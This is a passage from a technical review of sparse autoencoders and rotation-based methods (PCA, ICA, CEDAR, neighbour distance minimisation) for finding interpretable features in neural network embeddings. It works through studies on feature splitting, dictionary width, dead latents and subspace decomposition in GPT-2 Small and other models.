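Suppose two latents are each silent on some inputs, and let θ be the angle between their atoms. His condition concerns the ratio of the second latent's value to its mean over the whole dataset. Across the inputs where the first latent is silent, 1 − cos θ must lie between the smallest and largest of these ratios. The same must hold with the two latents exchanged.

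If a "dog" latent is active on 25% of inputs and a "labrador" latent on 5%, always together with "dog", then "labrador" is zero whenever "dog" is inactive. Both ends of the range are therefore zero, and the condition requires cos θ = 1, so the two atoms must be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain both latents as distinct directions.

If the "labrador" latent absorbs its share of "dog", the other latent responds only to other dogs. "Labrador" then ranges from zero to 20 times its mean when "other dogs" is inactive, and "other dogs" ranges from zero to 5 times its mean when "labrador" is inactive. Since 1 − cos θ is never more than 2, this pair meets the condition at any angle. Splitting "dog" into a latent for each breed works for the same reason, since both changes turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive classes.

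Independent features stay whole because when one is absent, the other can still take any of its values. Correlated features can also stay whole if both are sometimes absent and each sometimes occurs strongly without the other. Mutually exclusive categories meet the condition, whatever the angle between their directions, if at least half of the inputs belong to none of them.

Dorrell tested the condition on an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small. On the kind of web text used for training, he found no violations among about 14 million ordered pairs of 3,700 sufficiently active latents. He did find violations on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, most of them hierarchies. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was. A latent that seems to have a clear meaning on one dataset may therefore relate quite differently to other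 latents on another dataset.

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets it may not be optimal. But when splitting leaves a dictionary without a general latent, the network may still have the general feature, because the loss would remove such a latent even if the network had the feature.

### How far splitting can go

If an input activates two latents with different atoms, a new atom pointing at that input gives the same reconstruction with a smaller sum of latent values. Dorrell shows that an optimal dictionary of unlimited width can therefore have a separate atom for every direction from the offset b to an input.

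Splitting can stop sooner because the penalty makes it optimal to leave a small residual. When the loss counts half the squared error, as in the earlier circle calculation, another latent can lower it only if some input has a residual longer than λ.

This argument also applies to combinations of independent features. Suppose all features have perpendicular directions and strength 1, and every input gets the code that minimizes the loss, which is the full squared error plus the L1 penalty with λ = 0.1. If a feature has no latent, adding one lowers the loss by 0.90 on each input that contains the feature. If two features already have latents, adding one for their combination lowers the loss by only 0.056 on each input that contains both. So a combination must be about 16 times as common as a missing feature for its latent to lower the total loss as much.

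A very wide dictionary may gain latents for common combinations of features as well as for rare features. For example, two independent features that are each present in 5% of inputs occur together in 0.25% of inputs. A latent for their combination is worth as much as a latent for a feature the dictionary lacks that occurs in about one input in 6,400.

In a simpler case, two latents represent the same line, one for each direction along it. Dorrell proves that an ideal dictionary needs at most two latents, with opposite atoms, for data that vary along one line. He connects this result with latents in Gemma 2 that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens and come in opposite pairs. These pairs disappear if the encoder selects latents by absolute value and lets them be negative, so the duplication comes from requiring latents to be nonnegative.

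Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, tested whether feature counts level off as the dictionary widens. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three small tasks, each of which asks whether the number of ones among four bits is odd. They then trained autoencoders with 32 to 1,024 latents on the hidden layer. The effective number of features was

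F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is latent i's share of the total activity over the dataset. Two equally active latents count as 2, while two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Dead latents add nothing.

With an L1 penalty weight of 0.1 or more, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weight of 0.01, it was still growing at the largest width. A weight of 10 suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues attribute the continued growth to splitting. This fits the theory, because with a smaller penalty, new latents stay useful until the residuals are much shorter.

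The parity test shows at what point further widening stops mattering. This is compatible with the first-letter experiment, which compared autoencoders at given widths and found more splitting and absorption in the sparser ones. At a given width, stronger pressure towards sparsity makes merged atoms more valuable.

The levelling off is encouraging but limited evidence. F can stay stable while the number of latents grows, because adding many rarely active latents hardly changes it. Bereska and colleagues also used the same weights for the encoder and decoder, so a general latent cannot gain a negative encoder component for a specific feature without also changing its atom. This makes absorption harder than in a standard autoencoder.

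### What a doubling of width adds

Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, compared dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents for a layer of GPT-2 Small with 768 dimensions. They called a latent in the wider of two dictionaries novel if its atom had a cosine of at most 0.7 with every atom in the narrower one. They then added the latents of the 1,536-latent dictionary to the 768-latent dictionary one at a time and measured the change in reconstruction error:

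| Latents in the wider dictionary | Lowered the error | Raised the error |
|---|---|---|
| Novel | 628 | 29 |
| Similar to an existing latent | 281 | 598 |

By this definition, 657 of the 1,536 latents (43%) were novel, although Bussmann and Leask's summary gives the share as about 35%. One novel latent responded to "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest atom in the narrower dictionary was only 0.35. Adding all the novel latents at once lowered the error by almost 10%.

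Some of the remaining 57% were still useful, because a latent can fail the stitching test even though it represents a detail that the narrower dictionary lacks. In the base64 example, the general atom has a cosine of 0.95 with the atom for digits in base64, so the digit latent counts as similar. If we add the digit latent to the narrow dictionary and leave the general latent active, the reconstruction includes the base64 direction twice, and the squared error on digit tokens rises from 0.125 to 1.125. If the digit latent replaces the general one on those tokens, the error falls to zero.

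Bussmann and Leask also replaced latents in the narrower dictionary with their more specific counterparts. Most replacements raised the error slightly but reduced the number of active latents. They then stitched together dictionaries by adding only latents that differed enough from those already included. One stitched dictionary with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary dictionary with 98,304, but stitched dictionaries activated many more latents. One with 10,485 latents had about 110 active on average, compared with 44 for an ordinary dictionary with 12,288. Some latents that look redundant therefore help keep the code sparse.

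Their ordinary dictionaries nearly isolate the effect of width, because the average number of active latents stayed between 42 and 44 as the total grew from 3,072 to 98,304. This 32-fold increase reduced the squared error by about 40%, from 1.89 to 1.14. The first doubling reduced the error by 14%, and the last by only 5%.

Chanin and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Bussmann and others trained a second, "meta" autoencoder on the atoms of an existing dictionary. It broke the atom for "Einstein" into components for "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Absorption would lead us to expect the last component. The "Einstein" latent may add no new direction to the dictionary, but it allows one active latent to represent what would otherwise take three.

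### Near-duplicates and dead latents

Suppose two latents have the same atom. If reconstructing an input requires a value of 2 along that atom, one latent can supply all of it or each can supply 1. The L1 penalty is the same either way, so it does nothing to remove exact duplicates. A top-k rule discourages both latents from activating on the same input, but it doesn't discourage keeping two copies that activate on different inputs. A duplicate disappears only if training changes it into a more useful latent.

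The choice of training objective can produce many latents for one direction. Shi and colleagues report a case from 2024 work by Braun and colleagues, in which a standard autoencoder used 593 latents for the direction of highest variance in one layer. An autoencoder trained to preserve the network's outputs used only two. Changing the embedding along that direction had almost no effect on the network's behaviour beyond the first token of a text. Reconstruction training rewards accuracy along high-variance directions whether or not the network uses them.

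A latent is dead if its value is zero for every input, because its score is always negative or never among the k largest. The reconstruction error then provides no gradient to update it. A dead latent wastes memory and computation but doesn't affect the codes or the distances between them. It is also hard to distinguish from a latent for a very rare feature. For example, some of the latents that were never active in the widest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet might have become active in a larger sample.

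In *Med-SegLens*, Ahmed, Mohammed and Asilian Bidgoli (2026) tried dictionaries with expansion factors of 8, 16 and 32 on a network that outlines tumours in brain scans. The wider dictionaries split features more finely but had a substantially higher share of dead latents, while the narrowest had broader latents that were harder to interpret. They chose a factor of 16 as a compromise.

A penalty on the weights can remove many surplus latents during training. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added the sum of squared weights to the loss of top-k autoencoders for Pythia-70M, a small language model. They fixed the length of every atom at 1, so the penalty could shrink only the encoder weights. If a latent improves the reconstruction too little to offset the penalty on its encoder weights, those weights shrink to zero.

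With 40 active latents per token, about 90% of the 16,384 latents collapsed, leaving 1,699. The dictionary was still overcomplete, with 3.3 times as many latents as the embedding's 512 dimensions. On a standard set of benchmarks, autoencoders with a weight penalty were often among those with the best trade-offs between scores.

Jedryszek and Crook also tested steering by adding a latent's atom to the embeddings while the model wrote text. A language model judged whether the text had moved towards the latent's supposed meaning. Steering succeeded 6.3% of the time without the weight penalty and 13.0% with it.

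This comparison includes only latents for which an automatic method produced a valid explanation. The method did so for all 300 latents sampled without the penalty, but for only 185 of the 300 sampled with it. If we count the 115 unexplained latents as failures, the rate with the penalty drops to 8.0%, and the remaining difference could easily be chance. The penalty may still make the explained latents easier to steer.

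The collapse also does not prove that 90% of the original latents were redundant. A rare feature contributes little to the average error, so the penalty could remove its latent along with the duplicates. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary autoencoder with about 1,500 latents would learn similar features, but they did not train one. Training one would show whether the weight penalty does more than reduce the number of latents. The collapse depends on the type of autoencoder, since it did not happen in the same way when the limit on active latents applied to a batch of tokens instead of each token.

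### Disagreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), cited by Jedryszek and Crook, found that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random weights learned substantially different latents. Jedryszek and Crook's own results for Pythia-70M agree. Without the weight penalty, fewer than 10% of atoms had a counterpart in another run with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Under a stricter test that required a one-to-one match in both atoms and encoder rows, fewer than 2% of latents were shared.

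With the penalty, about half of the surviving atoms had a counterpart, and about 35% of the surviving latents passed the stricter test. Part of that increase comes from removing latents that were not shared, but the number of shared latents also seems to have risen, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699).

Separate training runs can learn different atoms even when the dictionary is not very wide. Jedryszek and Crook also trained autoencoders on handwritten digits with an expansion factor of 2. In their basic setup, about 4% of atoms had a counterpart in another run. When they started the decoder as a copy of the encoder and fixed the length of the atoms, the share rose to 48%, with no weight penalty.

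Other studies have found much more agreement at large widths. Ahmed and colleagues compared autoencoders with an expansion factor of 16 for two separately trained networks, one for adult tumours and one for childhood tumours. The autoencoders shared 58.9% of their latents, even though a match required a cosine of at least 0.8 for both atoms and encoder rows. Most of the atoms in Peng and colleagues' 4,096-atom dictionaries for text embeddings also recurred in wider ones. These results come from different kinds of data and matching rules, so they do not show which factor matters most.

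Disagreement between runs is separate from redundancy within a dictionary. Suppose the inputs fill a circle, and each of two runs learns three atoms 120 degrees apart, combined with nonnegative coefficients. If one set is rotated 60 degrees from the other, no atom has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any atom in the other set. Both dictionaries still reconstruct the circle perfectly, and neither could do so with fewer atoms. Conversely, two runs could agree on every atom while both dictionaries contain two copies of each.

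If the embeddings are sparse sums of distinct atoms, the uniqueness theorem implies that a dictionary of the right width and sparsity that reproduces them exactly must consist of those atoms. If training runs keep producing different dictionaries, at least one of these conditions fails or training stops at different local minima. The extra latents may still be useful, because each run may have found a different part of a larger set of features.

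We could test whether two runs have learned different features by adding latents from one run to the other's dictionary and searching for the best codes again. If the reconstruction error falls with the same number of active latents, and falls by more than it would if we added the same number of latents from the dictionary's own run, the two runs have found different useful features. If neither run's latents improve the other's reconstruction, the two sets of latents probably represent the same content in different ways.

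### Telling useful detail from waste

The argument for splitting is that finer latents can represent real sub-types. Ahmed and colleagues found several latents for each class of tumour tissue, which distinguished the tissue by location, size, and whether it was diffuse or compact. A single latent for the class would merge these cases. Shi and colleagues also report a 2024 study by Karvonen and colleagues of networks trained on board games, where the true state of the board is known. Dictionaries with 8,192 latents represented the board better than those with 4,096, although measures that did not use the true state showed no difference.

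Scoring how well people or language models can describe latents is not enough to identify useful detail. Shi and colleagues report that, in an experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, control dictionaries with nearly random directions scored 0.87 on automatic interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

The stitching experiment suggests a better test, provided that we search for the best codes again after each change, so that a specific latent can replace a general one. We can remove a latent from the dictionary, find new codes for inputs that training did not use, and compare the errors on the inputs where it was active:

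| Result of removing the latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The error stays the same with the same number of active latents | The latent duplicates others |
| The error rises, but one or two more active latents restore it | The latent stands for a combination |
| The error rises, and a few more active latents do not restore it | The latent carries detail that the others lack |

In a dictionary with only a general latent and one for digits in base64, the digit latent would fall in the last row. The "Einstein" latent would probably fall in the middle row. Whether a combination is worth keeping depends on the purpose. Combining components shortens the code, and "Einstein" is a more useful label than three separate components, but someone looking for every word that starts with E would miss "Einstein".

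The search must use inputs where the latent was active, because averaging over the whole dataset would make every rare latent look like waste. It should also allow only a few extra active latents, because the remaining atoms can reproduce any input if they span the whole embedding space and enough latents are active.

Lower error still does not mean that the network uses the detail, as the 593 latents for a nearly inert direction show. We can test this for split latents by changing an embedding along the difference between two of their atoms, for example from a digit in base64 to a letter, while keeping the general part fixed. If the network's output changes as expected from the labels, the network uses the distinction. If the output does not change, the distinction may just not matter for the chosen inputs, so the test needs tasks in which the two sub-types should lead to different outputs.

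## Finding interpretable axes by rotation, without extra dimensions

Tests like these separate useful latents from wasted ones after someone has trained a wide dictionary. Anyone who suspects that most of the extra latents are wasted could instead look for better axes in the space the network already uses.

Kubaty and colleagues hypothesize that the axes are badly placed, and call this basis misalignment. They want a rotation after which a few coordinates carry most of each embedding's squared length, and each axis stands for the same property throughout the dataset. They also want the axes to compete, so that no axis repeats another.

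The hypothesis could be wrong. If the embeddings were Gaussian with the same spread in every direction, the ten largest of 768 coordinates would carry about 10% of the squared length under any rotation. A useful rotation has to concentrate much more of the squared length in ten coordinates. Even a very good rotation would not prove that the network has enough dimensions, because rarer features could still lack an axis of their own.

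### PCA looks for variance

PCA is the most familiar way to choose new perpendicular axes. The first axis points in the direction in which the embeddings vary most, the second in the direction of greatest remaining variance, and so on. Let the embeddings have mean zero, and let the columns of V be r perpendicular axes of length 1. The first r PCA axes minimise the average of

‖x − VVᵀx‖²

where VVᵀx is the projection of x onto the r axes.

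Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, point out that rotating the axes within their subspace doesn't change this loss. If Q is any r × r rotation, then (VQ)(VQ)ᵀ = VQQᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ. When r = d, the loss is zero for every rotation. Only the ordering by variance singles out particular axes.

That ordering fails when variances are equal. One common algorithm for PCA starts with a random vector, multiplies it repeatedly by the covariance matrix, and rescales it to length 1 each time. The component along the direction of largest variance grows fastest and eventually dominates. If two directions tie for the largest variance, both components grow at the same rate, and the algorithm ends at whatever mixture of the two was in the random vector.

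PCA recovers features that are perpendicular, uncorrelated and different in variance. But if two perpendicular features have the same variance and a positive correlation, however slight, PCA returns their sum and their difference, which are 45 degrees away from both.

### ICA looks for departures from normality

Independent component analysis (ICA) uses more than variance to find axes. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied it to embeddings in two steps. The first step, whitening, subtracts the mean, expresses each embedding along the PCA axes, and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Every direction then has a variance of 1, so variance can no longer be used to choose axes, as it is in PCA. The second step rotates the whitened embeddings until the values along each axis are as far as possible from a normal distribution.

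The second step uses the fact that a sum of independent quantities tends to be closer to a normal distribution than the quantities themselves. An axis that mixes several independent features therefore looks more normal than an axis that follows just one.

Suppose, for example, that two independent features are each absent from 90% of inputs. When present, they take normally distributed values with mean zero and a variance of 10, so the overall variance is 1. One measure of departure from normality is the average fourth power of the values, which is 3 for a normal distribution with variance 1. For each of these features, it is 30. If we turn the axes away from the features by an angle φ, it becomes

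30 − 13.5 sin²(2φ)

which falls to 16.5 at 45 degrees. PCA cannot distinguish these rotations, but the fourth power is highest when each axis follows one feature. If both features had normally distributed values on every input, the average would be 3 at every angle, and ICA would have nothing to find.

Whitening changes the distances between embeddings. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. After whitening, two embeddings that were 1 apart in the first direction are 0.5 apart, and two that were 1 apart in the second are 2 apart. We can undo the scaling, so no information is lost, but an input's nearest neighbours can change. This distortion occurs even with an expansion factor of 1 and no sparsity. The atoms that rebuild the original embedding from its ICA coordinates are also not perpendicular in general.

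### Axes that recur across languages

Yamagiwa and colleagues found that ICA axes often have a clear meaning. In one set of 300-dimensional word embeddings, "ferrari" had large values on an axis whose top words concerned cars and on another whose top words concerned Italy. To score each set of axes, they added an unrelated word to the top five words of each axis and measured how much it stood out. ICA scored 1.57, compared with 1.13 for PCA and 1.26 for varimax, an older rotation method. ICA embeddings also did best on average in analogy and word similarity tasks when they kept only the largest coordinates of each word.

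They then applied ICA separately to word embeddings for seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, with 50,000 words in each, and afterwards used translations to match the axes across languages. Many axes had a counterpart in every language, including axes for first names, ships and the sea, plants, and meals. PCA axes matched much less clearly. Some ICA axes also recurred in BERT, a language model, and in five image models.

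Because ICA processed each language alone, the agreement must come from the embeddings. A translation test gives a better idea of how far it extends. The table shows how often the nearest word in the other language was the correct translation, averaged over five languages paired with English:

| Word embeddings | Linear map | Orthogonal map | ICA | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained separately | 84.7% | 85.0% | 19.5% | 0.9% |
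| Trained separately, then distorted | 55.3% | 18.7% | 18.6% | 0.6% |
| Aligned in advance | 78.9% | 78.4% | 43.3% | 2.1% |
| Aligned in advance, then distorted | 51.4% | 20.2% | 43.3% | 0.4% |

The researchers fitted the two maps to pairs of translated words. The distortion was a different random rotation and rescaling for each language. It hardly affects ICA, because whitening reduces it to a rotation, and ICA's second step then finds the same axes.

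Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that ICA performs comparably to the fitted maps, but this is true only of the orthogonal map, and only on distorted embeddings. On the separately trained embeddings, an orthogonal map reached 85%, so the embeddings of different languages have very similar shapes up to a rotation. ICA recovered only part of that agreement. Whitening may explain some of the gap, since it enlarges directions in which the embeddings vary little, where noise may dominate.

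A later paper, *Revisiting Cosine Similarity via Normalized ICA-transformed Embeddings* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2024), shows what the rotation adds after whitening. The whitened embeddings of "ultraviolet" and "light" have a cosine similarity of 0.485. This is the sum of 300 products, one for each axis, and is the same on PCA and ICA axes. A single ICA axis for the spectrum contributes 0.296, about 61% of the total, whereas on the PCA axes the total comes from many small contributions. The researchers also found more than 100 axes with common meanings across five language and word embedding models, leaving most of each model's axes unmatched.

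### What dependence does to ICA

ICA assumes that features are independent, but real features are not. Oyama, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings*, measured the dependence between two axes by multiplying their squared values for each word and averaging over all words. After whitening, the average is 1 if the axes are independent. It was 1.93 for an axis about dishes and one about beer, and 0.99 for dishes and an axis whose top words included "statesman" and "astronomer". Pairs of axes with high averages tended to have related meanings.

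This kind of dependence does not necessarily make the search choose the wrong axes. In the example with two features, let c be the average product of the squared values, with c = 1 for independent features. If the signs of the two values remain independent, the average fourth power at 45 degrees is 15 + 1.5c. This stays below 30 until c reaches 10, when the features are always present together. At that point every rotation gives 30, so ICA cannot separate the features.

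Ordinary correlation is a bigger problem, because whitening forces all coordinates to be uncorrelated. If a network represents "dog" and "pet" along two directions, and the features tend to occur together, ICA cannot recover both exactly. At least one axis has to add or subtract some of the other feature.

### Orthogonal dictionary learning looks for sparsity

Unlike ICA, which finds sparse coordinates indirectly, orthogonal dictionary learning looks for them directly. It assumes that x = Dz plus a little noise, where D is a d × d matrix with perpendicular atoms of length 1 and most entries of z are zero. Such a dictionary is called complete because it has exactly as many independent atoms as dimensions. Because its atoms are orthonormal, the code is Dᵀx.

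To learn D, Buchanan and colleagues choose the orthogonal matrix that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of all entries of Dᵀx over the dataset. Because D is orthogonal, each code Dᵀx has the same length as x. Among codes of equal length, the sum is larger when fewer entries are far from zero. For example, it is 1 for the code (1, 0) and 0.5 for (0.707, 0.707). Minimising the sum of absolute values also works, since that sum is 1 for the first code and 1.41 for the second.

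Let W be Dᵀ, and let X be the matrix whose columns are the embeddings. The best W satisfies

W = P[(WX)³ Xᵀ]

where the cube applies to each entry separately and P replaces a matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. This suggests an algorithm: start with any rotation, compute the right-hand side, use the result as the new W, and repeat. Cubing enlarges the big entries relative to the small ones, so each round turns an axis towards the inputs that already have large values on it.

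The atoms of a complete dictionary do not have to be perpendicular. Buchanan and colleagues explain that a suitable rescaling of the data turns learning any invertible dictionary into learning one with perpendicular atoms. But this rescaling is a form of whitening, so it does not preserve distances exactly.

Without whitening, a sparsity objective also rewards variance. For example, Gaussian data with variances of 4 and 1 along two perpendicular directions is not sparse under any rotation. But the sum of the fourth powers of its two coordinates averages 51 along the PCA axes and 37.5 at 45 degrees to them, so maximising this sum returns the PCA axes. A rotation that concentrates embeddings in a few coordinates may therefore have found sparse features, directions of high variance, or some of each.

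### How CEDAR finds its rotation

CEDAR leaves out the whitening. It processes an embedding x in four steps:

1. Subtract b, the mean embedding of the training set.
2. Multiply by an orthogonal matrix U to obtain the rotated coordinates.
3. Keep the k coordinates with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
4. Multiply by Uᵀ, which reverses the rotation, and add b back.

Training changes only U to minimise the average L1 error ‖x − x̂‖₁, the sum of the absolute errors in the original coordinates. A standard sparse autoencoder applies its L1 penalty to the code instead.

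For the earlier input x = (1.3, 1.5), with b = 0 and k = 1, keeping one coordinate on the original axes gives a squared error of at least 1.69. If we rotate the axes to (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the coordinates become 1.98 and −0.14, and keeping the first leaves a squared error of 0.0196. The overcomplete dictionary needed a third atom to reach the same error. But the same rotation must be used for every input. For the input (1.3, 0), the rotated coordinates are 0.78 and −1.04, so keeping the second leaves a squared error of 0.61, whereas the three-atom dictionary reproduces this input exactly.

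Because U preserves lengths, the squared error equals the sum of the squares of the discarded coordinates, so keeping the largest coordinates minimizes it. The L1 error, unlike the squared error, depends on the original axes. An error vector of length 1 has an L1 error of 1 if it lies along one original axis and about 28 if it spreads evenly over all 768. The original axes therefore somewhat influence the learned rotation, even though the method is based on the idea that they are badly placed.

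Training starts with k equal to d, where every rotation reconstructs perfectly, and lowers k linearly to 10. At first CEDAR discards only the smallest coordinates, and each stage starts from the rotation the previous stage found. Kubaty and colleagues lower k gradually because an abrupt switch from a full code to a sparse one makes training difficult. Once k reaches 10, each training step uses a random value from 1 to 19, which keeps the average at 10 but prevents the rotation from specialising in a single sparsity level. They chose 10 because they thought more active axes would make the explanations harder to read.

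### Why the exponential gives a rotation

Gradient descent changes the entries of a matrix freely, and most changes to an orthogonal matrix would stop it from being orthogonal. CEDAR therefore trains an unrestricted matrix A and computes

U = exp(A − Aᵀ)

The exponential of a matrix K is the sum I + K + K²/2 + K³/6 + …, as for ordinary numbers. For a 2 × 2 matrix A with rows (a, b) and (c, e), the diagonal entries cancel in A − Aᵀ. What remains is θJ, where θ = c − b and J is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). Since J² = −I, the even powers in the sum are multiples of I and the odd powers are multiples of J:

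exp(θJ) = (1 − θ²/2 + θ⁴/24 − …)I + (θ − θ³/6 + …)J = cos θ I + sin θ J

This matrix has rows (cos θ, −sin θ) and (sin θ, cos θ), so it rotates the plane by the angle θ. The axes in the example correspond to θ = −0.927 radians, or about −53 degrees.

In any number of dimensions, transposing K = A − Aᵀ reverses its sign. The transpose of exp(K) is therefore exp(−K), which is also the inverse of exp(K). A matrix whose transpose is its inverse preserves all lengths and angles. The formula never produces a pure reflection, but this does not limit CEDAR, because reversing an axis does not change which coordinates have the largest absolute values.

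A rotation in 768 dimensions has 294,528 free parameters. The encoder and decoder matrices of a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 latents contain about 9.4 million, or 32 times as many. CEDAR therefore has far less freedom to fit patterns in the training data, whether accidental or real.

### Names and captions

Each rotated axis is a direction in the original embedding space, which CLIP uses for both images and text. Kubaty and colleagues compute the CLIP text embedding of each word in a list, then name each axis after the word whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. The images with the highest values on axis 347, named "lure", show caught fish and anglers. Other names include "printer" and "grandfather". They explain an image by listing the names of the axes on which it has the largest values.

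The procedure names every axis after the word with the highest cosine, however low that cosine is. The name also applies only to the positive end of the axis. Reversing an axis leaves the reconstruction unchanged but generally changes which word is closest, and CEDAR keeps large coordinates whether they are positive or negative. Images with strongly negative values on the "lure" axis have something in common, but the word "lure" does not describe what they share.

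For models that write captions, such as BLIP, the researchers pass the reconstruction directly to the model's text decoder, which they leave unchanged. BLIP represents an image as a sequence of embeddings, one for each visual token, and they apply CEDAR to each with the same rotation. With ten coordinates per embedding, the caption for a photograph of a husky was "a dog standing on the grass". They suggest generating several captions from the same sparse embeddings and looking for words that recur.

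Each visual token has its own ten axes, so the whole caption can draw on many more than ten. The text decoder can also fill gaps with plausible wording, so a fluent caption is not evidence of what any one axis contributed. Captioning in this way does not depend on rotation, because a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction also lies in the original embedding space and a text decoder could use it in the same way.

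### Distances before and after the top-k step

CEDAR preserves every distance and angle exactly through step 2. Kubaty and colleagues call the method lossless in its default form, which is true of the full list of rotated coordinates. But that list usually has 768 nonzero entries, like the original embedding, and the explanations use only the few that step 3 keeps.

The top-k step can shrink or increase distances. With k = 1, the rotated embeddings (1.98, −0.14) and (1.98, 0.14) are 0.28 apart, and both become (1.98, 0). The embeddings (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1) are only 0.014 apart, but they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are 1.41 apart. The two nearly parallel atoms in the earlier example produced the same kind of error, but the atoms here are perpendicular, so the error comes from sparsity alone.

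Because CEDAR's atoms are perpendicular, a search system can still compare the sparse codes without decoding them and make no further error.

A firmer limit is that CEDAR, like PCA and ICA, offers at most d axes, so it cannot give each of three lines in a plane its own axis. Kubaty and colleagues say that a rotation may also not be flexible enough, and propose other invertible maps for future work. An invertible linear map could fit features that are not perpendicular, but it would still have only d axes and would no longer preserve distances.

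At an FVU of 0.25, CEDAR keeps about 12 of 768 coordinates on average, far fewer than Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction would require. PCA axes with the same top-k rule would also require fewer, because real embeddings vary more in some directions than in others. Kubaty and colleagues compare CEDAR with sparse autoencoders and the unrotated embedding, but not with PCA or ICA axes. Adding those comparisons would show how much of the concentration in a few coordinates comes from sparse features.

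### Perpendicular subspaces instead of single axes

Badly placed axes and a shortage of dimensions could both be part of the explanation. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) suggests that many features come in groups where at most one member is present at a time. For example, the previous token can't be both "the" and "a". The members of such a group can therefore share a few dimensions with little interference. Features from different groups often occur together, so keeping the groups perpendicular would reduce interference between them. If the network is arranged this way, no rotation could give each feature its own axis, but one could still separate the groups.

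They first trained a toy network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features formed two groups of 20, and each group had one of its features present 75% of the time and none otherwise. The network put the groups in perpendicular five-dimensional subspaces and used superposition within each. When each group was instead empty 75% of the time, features from different groups rarely appeared together, and the subspaces were no longer quite perpendicular.

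Their method for finding such subspaces is neighbour distance minimisation. It needs only the embeddings, with no labels and no list of features:

1. Rotate the embeddings with an orthogonal matrix R and divide the coordinates into blocks of equal size.
2. Within each block, find each embedding's nearest neighbour in a large sample.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent to shorten the average distance to these neighbours.
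4. At intervals, merge pairs of blocks that still carry a lot of information about each other, and stop when no such pair remains.

To get an idea of why this works, imagine three mutually exclusive features with directions in a horizontal plane and two more along the vertical axis. Every embedding is the sum of one feature from each group. Projected onto the horizontal plane, the embeddings fall on three lines, and each has close neighbours. They cover an area and lie farther apart if we instead combine the vertical axis with one horizontal axis. The correct division therefore gives shorter distances between neighbours.

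Minimising neighbour distances within blocks can also be interpreted as minimising the sum of the blocks' entropies, because these distances provide an estimate of entropy, a measure of how widely a distribution spreads. A rotation doesn't change the entropy of the whole embedding, so a lower sum means that the blocks share less information. On this interpretation, the goal is to find independent blocks, much as the goal of ICA is to find independent axes. Huang and Hahn call the interpretation heuristic, partly because they minimise the distances, while the entropy estimate uses the logarithms of the distances.

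In the toy networks, the method found the correct subspaces for 40 features. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 features in 64 dimensions, the subspaces it found were nearly correct, but R sometimes got stuck with a block that mixed two groups.

### Subspaces in language models

For GPT-2 Small, Huang and Hahn started with 24 blocks of 32 dimensions and compared each embedding with about 400,000 others. The best settings left 11 to 13 subspaces in each of the four layers they studied. To interpret a subspace, they looked for other inputs whose embeddings pointed in nearly the same direction within it. For one occurrence of the token "a", four subspaces in one layer represented the token itself, the previous token "under", the position in the text, and the topic of licences and permission. These subspaces kept the same roles on other inputs.

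Huang and Hahn also tested whether the model uses the subspaces separately. Earlier research had worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and which information it holds at each layer. They changed one piece of this information, such as the order of the names, then copied the altered embedding into the original run one subspace at a time and measured the effect on the answer. If a single subspace holds that information, only replacing that subspace should affect the answer.

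In one of the five tests, the model had to continue a sentence with a year later than a given one. Replacing one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid answer by 30 percentage points. Replacing the next most important of the 13 subspaces lowered it by only 5 points.

To summarise such results, they used the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 if all subspaces have equal effects and close to 1 if a single subspace has all of the effect. A large subspace may have a large effect simply because it holds a bit of everything, so they also divided each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions or by its variance. Averaging their scores over the five tests gives:

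| Method | Unadjusted | Per dimension | Per unit of variance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour distance minimisation | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Clusters of sparse autoencoder atoms | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| PCA, better of two versions | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Random rotation | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.21 |

PCA scores poorly on every measure, so variance is a bad guide to which directions belong together. The advantage of neighbour distance minimisation over sparse autoencoders depends on the adjustments. Without them, the two methods score almost equally, and the clusters of autoencoder atoms score higher in two of the five tests. All the methods also used the subspace sizes from neighbour distance minimisation, which may have disadvantaged the others.

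Huang and Hahn used these same tests to choose the best of 24 settings, so 0.71 is probably somewhat too high. The result does not depend entirely on this choice, since 22 of the 24 settings had an overall score above 0.56.

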